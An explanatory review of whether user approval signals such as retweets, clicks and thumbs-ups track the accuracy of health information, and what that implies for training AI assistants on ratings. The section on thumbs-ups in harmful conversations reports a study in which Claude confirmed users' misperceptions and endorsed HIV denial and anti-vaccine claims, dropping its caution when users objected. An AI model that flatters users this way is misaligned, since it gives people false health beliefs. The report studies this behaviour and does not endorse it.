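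People also share things to show which group they belong to. This is an obvious explanation for sharing political news, but a much less obvious one for sharing a claim that vitamin C cures COVID-19. Experiments with health headlines can therefore test whether people share false claims even when party loyalty is not involved.

### Judging a claim and sharing it

For *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) showed 853 US adults 15 true and 15 false headlines about the virus in March 2020, laid out like Facebook posts. They randomly assigned participants to say either whether each headline was accurate or whether they would consider sharing it.

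Whether a headline was true had a large effect on how accurate people judged it to be (d = 0.66, where d is the difference between true and false headlines in standard deviations), but only a small effect on their willingness to share it (d = 0.12). For yes-or-no answers, these are gaps of at most about 33 and 6 percentage points. About a third more people were willing to share the false headlines than thought them accurate.

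Pennycook and colleagues' explanation for this gap is that people mostly want to share accurate news but don't think about accuracy when deciding what to share. Social media may distract them with the prospect of likes, or by mixing news with baby photos and animal videos, where accuracy is irrelevant. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) attributes a meaningful part of misinformation sharing to this inattention. Party loyalty does not explain the gap. Republicans and Democrats were about equally good at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the researchers left out the few political headlines.

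If people share false headlines because they aren't thinking about accuracy, a reminder should help. Pennycook and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 856 people, asking half of them to rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline before they saw the rest. The reminder made the difference in willingness to share true and false headlines 2.8 times as large, but the effect size (d) rose only from 0.05 to 0.14, so whether a headline was true still had little effect on willingness to share it.

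Later tests found a smaller effect. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the second experiment with 701 people and found no significant effect (p = 0.67). They then collected more data, as their plan required, and with 1,583 people found an effect about half the original size (p = 0.017, not corrected for testing twice). They also pointed out that Pennycook's team had predicted less sharing of false headlines, whereas the original result came mainly from more sharing of true ones. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined 20 experiments by their own group, with 26,863 participants, and found that reminders cut willingness to share false headlines by 10%.

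These results cast more doubt on reminders as a remedy than on the gap between sharing and reliability. Even in the replication, people who got no reminder were only slightly more willing to share true headlines than false ones (d = 0.10).

Another criticism is that the two questions were worded differently. Pennycook's team asked one group to judge a "claim" to the best of their knowledge and the other whether they would "consider" sharing a "story", and the first wording encourages more care. Bell and Buchner (2024), in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, tried both wordings with both questions in three experiments. The participants were 451 people in Germany (mostly students), 595 members of a German online panel, and 610 people in Britain.

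The wording of the question made no detectable difference when people judged accuracy. When they decided what to share, they separated true from false statements better if the question included the word "claim" and the phrase "to the best of your knowledge". A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that this wording closed 40% to 55% of the gap between judging and sharing. The rest remained even when the wording matched, so the original experiment exaggerated a real difference. Bell and Buchner think wording matters for sharing because people share for several reasons, such as gaining approval or starting a conversation, and a small cue can change how much each reason counts.

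All these experiments measured hypothetical sharing. Pennycook and colleagues cite evidence that headlines people say they would share do get more shares on Twitter, but that doesn't show how large the gap is in practice.

### Whether readers can check a medical claim

Inattention can explain a mistake only if the reader could have spotted the error by thinking about it. The experiments probably make readers look better at spotting errors than they are with ordinary medical questions. Bell and Buchner began with 100 statements on medicine, the environment and science, and kept the 20 true and 20 false ones that people in a preliminary study had classified most accurately. Even with these statements, people called 27% of the true ones inaccurate and 23% of the false ones accurate.

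The effect of a reminder also depends on the reader's own judgement. When Pennycook and colleagues compared individual headlines, the reminder increased sharing most for those that people already believed and reduced it most for those they already doubted (a correlation of 0.76). A false claim that sounds right could therefore spread more after a reminder. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, a study of Chinese readers, similarly found that participants were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had mistaken it for a true one. The vagueness of the claim's source did not predict sharing. Participants had judged the truth of each claim first, which probably made them think about accuracy more than they usually would.

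In the COVID-19 experiment, people with less scientific knowledge were worse at telling true headlines from false ones. So were people who tend to seek medical care even for minor problems. They believed more headlines of both kinds, especially the false ones. If such people also ask assistants more health questions, which seems likely, the users who give the most feedback may be worse than average at judging the answers.

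Readers who can't check a claim may rely on cues such as the author's apparent expertise or popularity. The experiments that Jenkins and colleagues reviewed, mostly on US students, found no consistent effect of popularity. In one experiment, having more followers made a celebrity more credible, but in another, participants trusted a post with 4,000 retweets less than one with 400. These cues are a poor substitute for medical knowledge, but they give readers some information from outside the post.

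### From a retweet to a thumbs-up

A retweet goes out to an audience, while a thumbs-up is one user's private rating of an answer to their own question, so follower counts and chains of retweets don't affect it. Users also have no followers to impress unless they post the answer elsewhere. The company knows how many answers it showed, so it can calculate an approval rate. These differences should make a thumbs-up a better measure of what the user thinks of the answer than a retweet would be.

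People probably pay more attention to accuracy in private chats. Someone scrolling through a feed has little reason to care whether a headline about vitamin C is true, but someone asking a chatbot why his chest tightens on the stairs has a strong reason to want the right answer. However, Bell and Buchner found that the wording of a question changes how much truth affects the response, and a thumbs-up button with no question attached leaves users to decide whether they are rating accuracy or something else.

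Users of private chats also can't check what they read, and the problem may be worse there. A fact-checker can look up the general claim in a headline, but an answer about one person's symptoms can be wrong for that person even if every sentence in it is true. For example, stress often does cause chest tightness, but an answer that reassures the user on that basis is wrong if it ignores that the tightness comes with effort. The user also loses most of the outside cues about whether to trust an answer. On Twitter, readers can see who wrote a post, and a doctor might reply to a bad one with a correction. In a chat, the same assistant writes both good and bad answers in the same confident tone.

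People will still like good news in a private chat, where it concerns their own body. A false headline about a cure may please a healthy reader a little, but the man on the stairs would be much more pleased to hear that he doesn't have heart disease.

A private answer also differs from a post because the assistant writes it for one user, who may have revealed which conclusion they prefer. For example, a man who asks whether his symptom is stress hints at the answer he wants. Someone tweeting has to write one text for thousands of readers who hope for different things.

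Suppose 1,000 people describe the same chest tightness. Half hope to hear that it is stress, and half suspect their heart and want to be taken seriously. Each person gives a thumbs-up 30% of the time to the answer they want and 10% of the time to the other. If everyone saw the same answer, "it's stress" and "see a doctor" would each get 200 thumbs-ups. An assistant that agreed with each user would get 300, but it would give 500 people the wrong advice. So even if popularity and accuracy are only weakly related among public posts, thumbs-ups in private chats could still strongly reward agreement.

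The retweet evidence suggests a hypothesis about thumbs-up data, that users will approve of a wrong health answer when the error is hard to spot and the conclusion is welcome. It doesn't show whether they do, or how often. Approval should track accuracy more closely in private chats because there is no audience, but tailoring answers to each user could have the opposite effect, and we can't tell from retweet counts which effect is larger. Testing the hypothesis requires both users' reactions to the answers and physicians' judgements of the same answers.

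## What happened when search engines and feeds ranked health content by engagement?

Search engines and social media feeds used engagement signals to rank health content years before AI assistants trained on them, with several problems. One large search engine's results were skewed towards claims that medical treatments work, beyond what the evidence supported. Facebook's staff found that promoting posts likely to be reshared in long chains helped false claims spread, and in 2020 the company stopped promoting health posts this way. Google and YouTube now favour recognised medical sources, using a source's authority as an indirect measure of accuracy.

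Ranking systems learn from engagement and then change what people see, so they are a closer precedent for assistants than the retweet counts.

### What people click in health searches

Clicks can train a search engine much as thumbs-ups train an assistant. If most people who type a question skip the first result and choose the third, the engine can move the third up. This works well when people want a restaurant's website, but people with a medical question choose a result from its title and a short caption, before reading the page and usually without knowing the right answer.

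In *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013), the Microsoft researcher Ryen White studied which results people choose when they search for answers to yes-or-no medical questions. Physicians supplied the correct answers, and human labellers marked whether each caption and page on a search engine answered yes or no. White then compared these labels with a large log of searches and clicks. If the physicians answer yes to half the questions, people who are good at finding the truth should end up on "yes" pages about half the time. Searchers favoured "yes" pages more than the physicians' answers justified, and the engine also usually favoured "yes", whatever the truth was. Hashavit, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Online Health Search* that White found the search result was wrong almost half the time.

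White and Hassan (2014), in *Content Bias in Online Health Search*, compared search results on whether 249 treatments work with Cochrane reviews, which pool the clinical trials on a question. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) reused this list of treatments in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*. They state that, on average, 80.69% of the top ten results reported that the treatment helped, 12.29% called the evidence inconclusive, and 7.01% reported that it did not help.

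Clicks were only one possible cause of this tilt. White and Hassan also found a bias in the index, the pages the engine draws its results from, so even a random selection of pages would have leaned towards "it helps". Queries containing "can" or "help" also produced more skewed results, perhaps because pages that recommend a treatment are more likely to use those words.

A ranker that learns from clicks can make an existing bias worse. Suppose a treatment doesn't work, but 30% of the people who notice a caption saying it does will click it, compared with 20% for a caption saying it doesn't. Eye-tracking studies cited by Pogacar and colleagues found that the third result gets about half the attention of the first. If 1,000 people search and the "doesn't work" page is first, it gets 200 clicks, while the "works" page in third place gets 150. An engine that only counts clicks would keep this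 order. An engine that corrects for the effect of position would measure people's preferences more accurately, but it would then put the incorrect "works" page first, where it would get 300 clicks to the other page's 100.

White and Horvitz warned in *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search* that ranking algorithms may learn to favour myths and common misconceptions if many searchers click on them. There is good evidence that people preferred "yes" answers and that search results leaned towards "yes", but the feedback loop between the two is inferred, and it remains unclear how much of the lean came from clicks.

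Clicks also don't always favour comforting answers. White and Horvitz cite earlier research in which alarming words in a caption, such as "heart attack" in the results for "chest pain", affected what people clicked. Someone with chest pain might click on the frightening result but later give a thumbs-up to the reassuring answer, because a click mostly shows what caught their attention and a thumbs-up shows how they felt about what they read. Search engines that learn from clicks may therefore exaggerate danger in diagnosis and benefits in treatment, but we can't assume that an assistant trained on approval would make the same errors.

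### How tilted results affect decisions

Pogacar and colleagues tested whether search results skewed toward correct or incorrect information affect how people judge treatments. They asked 60 people, mostly students, to decide whether each of ten treatments was helpful, unhelpful or of uncertain value. Five of the treatments worked and five did not. Participants judged two of the treatments without search results. For each of the other eight, they saw a page of ten results, either eight correct and two incorrect or the reverse.

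Participants were right 43% of the time without search results and 65% of the time with mostly correct results. With mostly incorrect results, they were right 23% of the time, which is worse than picking one of the three options at random. The position of the first correct result may also have mattered. When most results were correct, accuracy was 70% if a correct one came first and 59% if the top two were wrong, but this difference was not statistically significant.

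The researchers chose eight out of ten because it resembled the tilt that White and Hassan had measured. But the real tilt was towards "it helps", which is correct for a treatment that works. If half of all treatments worked, a real results page would resemble the mostly correct condition half the time and the mostly incorrect condition the other half. Average accuracy would then be about 44%, almost the same as with no search, but more of the errors would be beliefs in treatments that do nothing.

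Other experiments found a much smaller effect. In *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, White (2014) found that searching only slightly changed people's existing beliefs. Two differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. White asked people for their opinion before they searched, so anyone who changed their answer had to admit to having been wrong. Pogacar and colleagues avoided this by comparing answers given with and without results. They also used results that strongly favoured one answer, whereas some of the earlier experiments showed a balanced mix. When White ranked all the results for one answer above those for the other, people could be swayed, but not equally in both directions. When results supporting the correct answer came first, people were right 74.9% of the time if that answer was yes and at most 63.1% if it was no.

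### Facebook's exception for health posts

Facebook is the clearest example of a company removing an engagement signal from health content because of the harm it did. In January 2018 the company began ranking its News Feed by what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, describes how Facebook scored MSI. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. The company then adjusted the points for how closely the people involved were connected.

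The system gave an angry comment as many points as a grateful one. Without the adjustment for closeness, a correct post about a vaccine with 200 likes would earn 200 points, while a false post with 20 likes and 20 long comments, all objecting to it, would earn 620.

The change worked by Facebook's main measures, slowing a decline in comments and mostly increasing the number of daily users. But the company's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users over the same summer and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Engagement was therefore an unreliable guide even to users' own opinion of what they saw, quite apart from whether it was true. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and "fad/junky science", although BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in how posts were ranked.

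The data scientists eventually focused on one part of the formula, "downstream MSI", which predicted how likely people were to share or comment on a post as it passed along a chain of reshares. A post could rank highly in someone's feed because strangers several steps away would probably react to it. In early tests, reducing the role of this prediction for civic and health information made false content spread less, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020. Hagey and Horwitz do not report how much less it spread, and the tests measured what circulated, not what users came to believe or do about their health.

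That April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other topics. According to her memo about the meeting, Mark Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", MSI being the measure that had caused the problem. In August 2021 Facebook expanded tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive topics such as politics, relying on engagement did more harm than good.

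An undated internal memo, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, gives a practical reason to go beyond civic and health posts. A rule for particular topics works only if the software can recognise them, and Facebook's classifier for civic posts missed many in countries at risk of violence. The team therefore planned a month-long test in most of those countries. It would remove the downstream prediction from every kind of post for one group of users, show a second group fewer posts from deep in a reshare chain, and slow down fast-moving reshares for a third. Each group would contain 1% of users, with another 1% as a control. The team planned to measure misinformation and inflammatory content alongside MSI and the number of visits. An AI company that wanted to leave health conversations out of its engagement training would also have trouble recognising them, since a conversation about stress at work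 can turn into one about chest pain.

Facebook also reduced the weight of the angry emoji. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, reports that the company's researchers had found in 2018 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain health misinformation and anti-vaccine material. Lowering the weight limited the spread of such posts, and the company later set it to zero. A later Wall Street Journal report, quoted by Election Law Blog, describes a broader overhaul in which Facebook promoted political and health posts that users considered worth their time over posts that merely provoked them. Ranking posts by users' considered opinions is probably better than ranking them by reactions, but someone can sincerely think that a false cure was worth reading about. None of these documents is recent enough to show how Facebook ranks health posts in 2026.

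### Google's and YouTube's preference for medical sources

Google's human raters check search results against written standards that are stricter for health. The *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025) place health in a category called "Your Money or Your Life", for topics where bad information could seriously harm someone. The examples include heart attack symptoms and when to go to the emergency room, so the question from the man on the stairs would clearly belong there. How often to replace a toothbrush is a borderline case. Google tells raters to apply very high standards to pages on clear cases, because even mild inaccuracies could do harm.

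The raters do not need medical training. Google asks them to have experience as ordinary web users, to know the guidelines thoroughly and to practise. They can find out who runs a website much more easily than whether its advice about a drug is right, which helps explain why source authority counts for so much. In its overview of the guidelines, Google says that many people would consider, for example, a health site produced by a medical institution, with content from doctors, to be expert and trustworthy.

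Google uses raters' judgements to decide whether a change that engineers propose to the ranking system is an improvement. Raters typically compare the current results with the new ones side by side, and their ratings do not directly move a page up or down. An AI company does something similar when it chooses between two finished models, but Google's raters follow a written standard and are not the people who needed the answer. In May 2026 John Mueller of Google repeated that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking", as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported. The guidelines describe the results Google wants, but don't show how far the ranking system achieves them.

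The policy has changed little recently. The last update, in September 2025, revised the definitions of the sensitive categories and added examples of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above some search results. Google called the update minor, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. That version was still current in April 2026, according to *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), from the search marketing blog TheGuideX.

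YouTube, which Google owns, relies on credentials more openly. In 2021 it began labelling videos from health organisations that meet its standards and showing them in a separate row in searches for certain health topics. It later let individual doctors and nurses apply. However, Kang and colleagues graded health professionals' videos and found that a credential is weak protection against poor evidence.

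### Whether people now find the right answer

Hashavit and colleagues independently tested ordinary search engines, though their study was not designed to test any one company's policy. They gave 117 people stories about a friend who was considering a treatment and asked them to find out whether it worked, using any search engine they liked. Most used Google, Bing or another common engine. The researchers paid a bonus for each correct answer and took it away for each wrong one. Three physicians had determined the correct answers for 40 treatments by reading the Cochrane reviews.

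The sites that participants used most were all reputable, led by PubMed, a database of medical research papers, which accounted for 31% of the answers. Yet only 47% of the participants' answers were right. They overestimated the treatment in 34% of cases and underestimated it in 19%. Nobody can overestimate a treatment that works or underestimate one that doesn't, so it is fairer to count only the questions where each error was possible. By that count, they overestimated treatments about 52% of the time and underestimated them about 30%.

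Among answers based on the main sites, those based on PubMed were the least accurate and the most likely to overestimate a treatment. Single studies often report positive results that a review of all the trials does not support, and most people can't tell how much weight one paper deserves. Careful pages can also mislead readers. One participant wrongly concluded that melatonin treats dementia from a Mayo Clinic sentence that said only that it might improve sleep and reduce evening confusion in people with dementia.

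The study has no earlier measurement for comparison, so it can't show whether search had improved since White's studies. It does show that sending people to recognised sources is not enough to give them the right answer. An assistant could do better than a search engine because it can explain that the Mayo Clinic sentence is about sleep.

*Compensating for Bias in Search Results* (Horvitz, Awadallah and White, 2016), a Microsoft patent application, proposes that a search engine compare results with a trusted reference such as the Cochrane reviews, flag those that disagree, and move them down. The search engine could also show two lists, one weighted more toward popularity and the other toward truth. For searches about symptoms, it could add how likely each condition is. The application is not evidence that Microsoft built any of this, and the comparison needs a reference that covers the question,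 which is hard to find for rare conditions and new treatments.

### Official errors and patients' experience

Critics of these policies object that recognised authorities are sometimes wrong, and that a system that favours them will spread their errors and hide the people who noticed them. Until April 2020, for example, the CDC told healthy Americans they did not need to wear masks in public. A feed that put the CDC first would have pushed down doctors who were already arguing for masks.

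Patients can also know things that no authority has published. A rule allowing only videos from medical institutions would have removed every video in the TikTok study of topical steroid withdrawal, including people's own descriptions of a poorly understood condition as well as the bad advice about moisturisers.

Google's guidelines address the second complaint better than the first. They list sharing a personal experience as a legitimate purpose for a page, and under them raters should not treat one type of page as better than another if it was made to help people. They also treat an opinion about whether some exercise is inferior as mostly a matter of preference. A patient's account of living with a condition can therefore rate well, while the same patient's advice on when to go to hospital has to meet a much higher standard. This distinction is sensible, but many posts contain both personal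 experience and advice.

The best argument for favouring authorities, despite their errors, is that they are wrong less often than other people, as the doctors' ratings of Saudi tweets suggested. Favouring them would reduce errors overall, but it would also hide many accurate posts by other people. When authorities were wrong, everyone would see the same wrong advice and fewer people would see it challenged. Favouring authorities is therefore safest on settled questions, such as the signs of a heart attack, and riskiest on new ones.

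Facebook's change to downstream MSI largely avoids this argument. The company stopped giving posts extra reach for their predicted reshares, regardless of who wrote them, so it did not have to decide which source was right. *Big Levers* describes such measures as easier to defend for this reason. A company can stop rewarding engagement on health content without rewarding official approval instead, but it still needs some other way to choose what to show.

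### From choosing pages to writing answers

A ranking system chooses among existing pages. However strongly it favours good news about a treatment, it can show a false claim only if someone has published it, and the reader can usually see who published it and read the other results. Even the skewed result pages in White and Hassan's study included some results that contradicted the others. Training an assistant on engagement changes what it writes, so it can produce a reassuring answer that nobody has published, fitted to one person's symptoms and hopes, and usually with no other answers beside it.

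Ranking by engagement also changes what people write, so it differs less from training a model than it first appears. Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the 2018 ranking change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Peretti told Facebook that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". But those writers had to notice what the ranking rewarded and decide to go along with it, and some could refuse. Reinforcement learning makes the same adjustment automatically, without any writer's agreement, across every topic it covers.

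The ranking cases show that ranking by engagement can make accurate health information less prominent, and that a company can reduce the damage by removing a signal. We can't infer from them how strongly engagement would affect an assistant's accuracy, because that depends on whether users prefer the accurate answer when they rate text written for them.

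## Do people give higher ratings to more accurate health answers?

People with no stake in a health answer seem to rate accurate answers slightly higher than inaccurate ones. This difference can reverse when someone hopes for the inaccurate answer, as some patients do when they want antibiotics for a cold. There appears to be no public dataset showing how thumbs-ups relate to accuracy when users receive different answers to the same health question, so the evidence comes from lay raters, rated conversations on other subjects, and patients' ratings of their doctors.

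These sources test different parts of the hypothesis that users approve of a wrong answer when the error is hard to spot and the conclusion is welcome. Experiments with lay raters mainly show whether people can spot the error, while studies of patients show how people respond when they want a particular answer.

### Lay ratings of AI answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test, in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions. In one example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The HealthTap doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to.

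Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. The researchers used these judgments to class 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. They selected 30 answers from each group and 30 by HealthTap doctors. In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| Rating | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
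|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Shekar and colleagues emphasise that people trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers. For training, the comparison between accurate and inaccurate AI answers matters more, because a reward model is used to rank answers from the same assistant. The accurate AI answers scored slightly higher on every measure. The differences in trust and satisfaction are about a fifth of a standard deviation, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.1. That correlation is positive, but about as weak as most of those for retweets and likes. If we picked one accurate and one inaccurate answer's trust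 rating at random, the accurate answer's would be higher about 56% of the time, counting ties as half.

The question about validity is the closest to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If a company collected these ratings on equal numbers of accurate and inaccurate answers, 52% of the answers people called valid would be accurate, barely better than chance, while 72% of those they called invalid would be inaccurate. A lay reader's rejection is therefore much more informative than their approval, but people rejected only about 9% of the AI answers.

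The true relationship could be stronger than the measured one, because the study sorted the answers crudely. An answer that got one "yes" and three "maybes" counted as low accuracy, so that group included answers that no physician had called wrong. The four physicians also knew they were judging AI answers, which probably made them harsher. When six other physicians judged the AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers much lower.

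The relationship between accuracy and ratings may also be weaker for current assistants. GPT-3 made obvious mistakes that newer models rarely make, and the errors that remain are probably harder for a lay reader to notice. The answers in the experiment averaged about 40 words, whereas a modern assistant often writes several paragraphs, which makes an error easier to miss.

People's ratings seem to have depended more on how well they understood an answer than on whether it was right. The doctors had typed quickly and often carelessly, and people found their answers harder to follow. The gap in understanding between the accurate AI answers and the doctors' answers was six times the gap between accurate and inaccurate AI answers. Training on ratings like these would probably make answers clearer, which patients need, but only very slightly more accurate.

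Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about thumbs-ups. Each question had only one AI answer, so the accurate and inaccurate answers were responses to different questions, and people may have found some questions easier to judge. The raters were also not the patients. The researchers asked them to imagine having the problem, but they had no personal stake in the answers, as a patient hoping to avoid a chest tube would have in the answer about lung surgery.

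### Recognising the right suggestion

What users do after reading an answer can also show whether they recognised it as correct. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that influenced their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine.

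The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, partly because people didn't mention important symptoms. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included a relevant condition. So in roughly half of the conversations where the model mentioned one, the user left it out of their final answer.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. If they had picked from the models' suggestions at random, we would expect about 34% to be correct, so their own judgement added fewer than five percentage points. Participants could also add conditions they had thought of themselves, and some may have stopped at one condition to save effort, so this is an imperfect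 test of whether they could recognise correct suggestions. Still, people who could reliably tell good suggestions from bad ones would have done much better.

Participants were more confident in their choice of care when it was correct, but their overall opinion of the tool did not match how much it had helped them. GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes (p < 0.0001), although they had chosen the right level of care no more often and had identified relevant conditions less often. Llama 3 users did almost as well as GPT-4o users on the tasks but were no more willing than the control group to recommend language models. People may have liked something about GPT-4o's manner, and a company relying on user approval would have counted that as success.

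Users can steer a conversation towards the answer they expect. Several participants asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed what the model was likely to discuss. One participant trusted the answer because the AI seemed confident. Another held back a symptom and used it later to test the model's suggestion, but few people check an answer so carefully.

Bean and colleagues ran the trial in 2024, and current models are much better at medicine. Better models would suggest fewer wrong conditions, so users would have fewer to rule out, but users may not have gotten better at telling which suggestions are wrong.

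### Thumbs-ups in potentially harmful conversations

The participants in both experiments were dealing with someone else's symptoms. Users who click thumbs-up in a real chat are usually reacting to an answer about their own life, so their ratings are more relevant even when a company can't verify the facts. For the Anthropic-led paper *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated up or down.

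The researchers looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, where the assistant could give a user false beliefs or the user hands it moral judgements or personal decisions. The false beliefs category, which they call reality distortion, is the closest to inaccuracy. A version of Claude graded each conversation from none to severe. A moderate grade for reality distortion could mean that the assistant had failed to challenge a misperception, and a severe grade that it had confirmed a delusion or made up information.

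Conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion got a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average rated conversation, as did conversations in which users handed over judgements or decisions to the assistant. In a larger sample, reality distortion came mostly from the assistant agreeing with what users already believed and rarely from it making things up. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it, and then built on it.

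Sharma and colleagues do not report ratings for health conversations separately. They found that the pattern was consistent across all subjects and published only the combined result. In their other sample, 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, about 5% of conversations on healthcare and wellness had at least moderate disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% for software development. In one group of severe cases about medicine, Claude endorsed HIV denial, diagnosis from the iris and false claims about vaccines, and it gave up its initial caution when users objected. The researchers give no thumbs-up rate for that group.

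The study also looked for signs that users had already come to harm. When users had adopted a false belief, the share of thumbs-ups was again above average. When they had taken an action they regretted, such as sending a partner a message that Claude had written, the share was far below average. This is what we would expect if users rate flawed answers highly unless they notice the errors.

However, the comparison is partly circular. The researchers identified adopted beliefs from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which obviously come from pleased users, and regretted actions from remarks such as "it wasn't me", which obviously don't. The grades for potential harm mostly avoid this problem because they don't depend on the user's later reaction.

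Even so, the result doesn't establish that users prefer worse answers. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more honest reply. People who share personal beliefs with an assistant may rate it generously because they enjoy the company, while people who ask for code click thumbs-down when it doesn't run. The same pattern appears within each subject, so such differences are less likely to explain the whole result, but conversations within a subject also vary. The grading was also imprecise. The researchers validated it by checking that over 95% of grades were within one level of a human's, which on a four-level scale allows confusion between mild and moderate.

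In a separate test, the researchers used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used its scores to select from 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts (best-of-n selection). This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much, whereas raw thumbs-ups appeared to favour such answers.

### Patient satisfaction, spending and deaths

Health systems have used patients' ratings as feedback for much longer than AI developers have used ratings from users. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* explains that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals more if they score well on a standard patient survey. This gives doctors a reason to please patients, much as training on ratings rewards an assistant for pleasing users.

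According to the review *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a well-known 2012 study by Fenton and colleagues found that more satisfied patients were less likely to visit an emergency department. But the most satisfied patients were also more likely to be hospitalized, cost more to treat, spent more on prescription drugs and had higher mortality. One interpretation is that doctors keep patients happy with tests, drugs and admissions that don't help them and sometimes hurt them.

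Another explanation is that seriously ill patients are more satisfied with their care. They see their doctors more often and may be more grateful, and their care also costs more and they die sooner. *Data-Driven Identification of Risk Factors of Patient Satisfaction*, a study of a large city hospital, supports this explanation. Patients with tumours, pneumonia or diabetes tended to be more satisfied, and patients with viral infections less so. If people with cancer give higher ratings than people with colds, deaths will be more common among satisfied patients even if every doctor gives perfect care. Researchers can adjust only for the differences in illness that they have measured.

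Other data make this explanation less convincing. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* analysed a national survey of 10,157 US adults and found that people in better physical and mental health were more satisfied. That should make satisfied patients live longer, but Fenton and colleagues found the opposite. Both studies found that people who spent more were more satisfied, but high spending is not a sign of bad care. The *Primer* cites a review of 61 studies of quality and cost, in which 34% found that better care cost more, 30% found that it cost less and 36% found no association.

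Studies of hospitals often find that satisfaction and quality rise together. *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites Boulding and colleagues, who found that patients satisfied with their inpatient care and discharge planning had a lower risk of readmission within 30 days. The *Primer* cites Tsai and colleagues, who found that Medicare spent $2,698 less per patient over 30 days on major surgery at hospitals with high satisfaction, after adjusting for patient risk and hospital type. Most of the difference came from less care after discharge, including fewer readmissions.

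These results conflict less than they appear to, because patients were judging different things. A surgical patient can tell whether a nurse explained how to look after the wound, and that explanation probably prevents readmissions. But the patient usually can't tell whether the operation was necessary. Hospital averages can also hide the opposite pattern among individual patients. A hospital with good staff can have happy, healthy patients overall even if patients who get an unnecessary scan are happier than those who don't. Satisfaction may therefore be more useful for comparing hospitals, or assistants, than for scoring single decisions.

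None of these studies randomly assigned patients to be satisfied, so they cannot show whether pleasing patients causes deaths or prevents readmissions. They are also weak evidence about accuracy, because satisfaction includes things like food and waiting times.

### Ratings and antibiotics

Antibiotic prescribing is a better test because the right answer is clear. Viruses cause most coughs and colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses, so a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a cold is almost always wrong. Telemedicine companies ask patients to rate the doctor right after a video visit, and that rating closely resembles a thumbs-up in a chat.

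*Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes a study of more than 12,000 video visits for children with respiratory infections. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in over half of the visits, and those who did were "more than three times" as likely to get five stars. That figure compares odds, but the gap in percentages is smaller: parents gave five stars to 93.4% of visits with an antibiotic and 80.8% of the others. Jeffrey Gerber, who runs a programme on antibiotic use at a Philadelphia children's hospital, said in The Hospitalist's *DTC telemedicine* that prescribing an antibiotic was the best way to get a five-star rating. Some of these children may have needed antibiotics, so a high rating doesn't always mean the doctor made a mistake.

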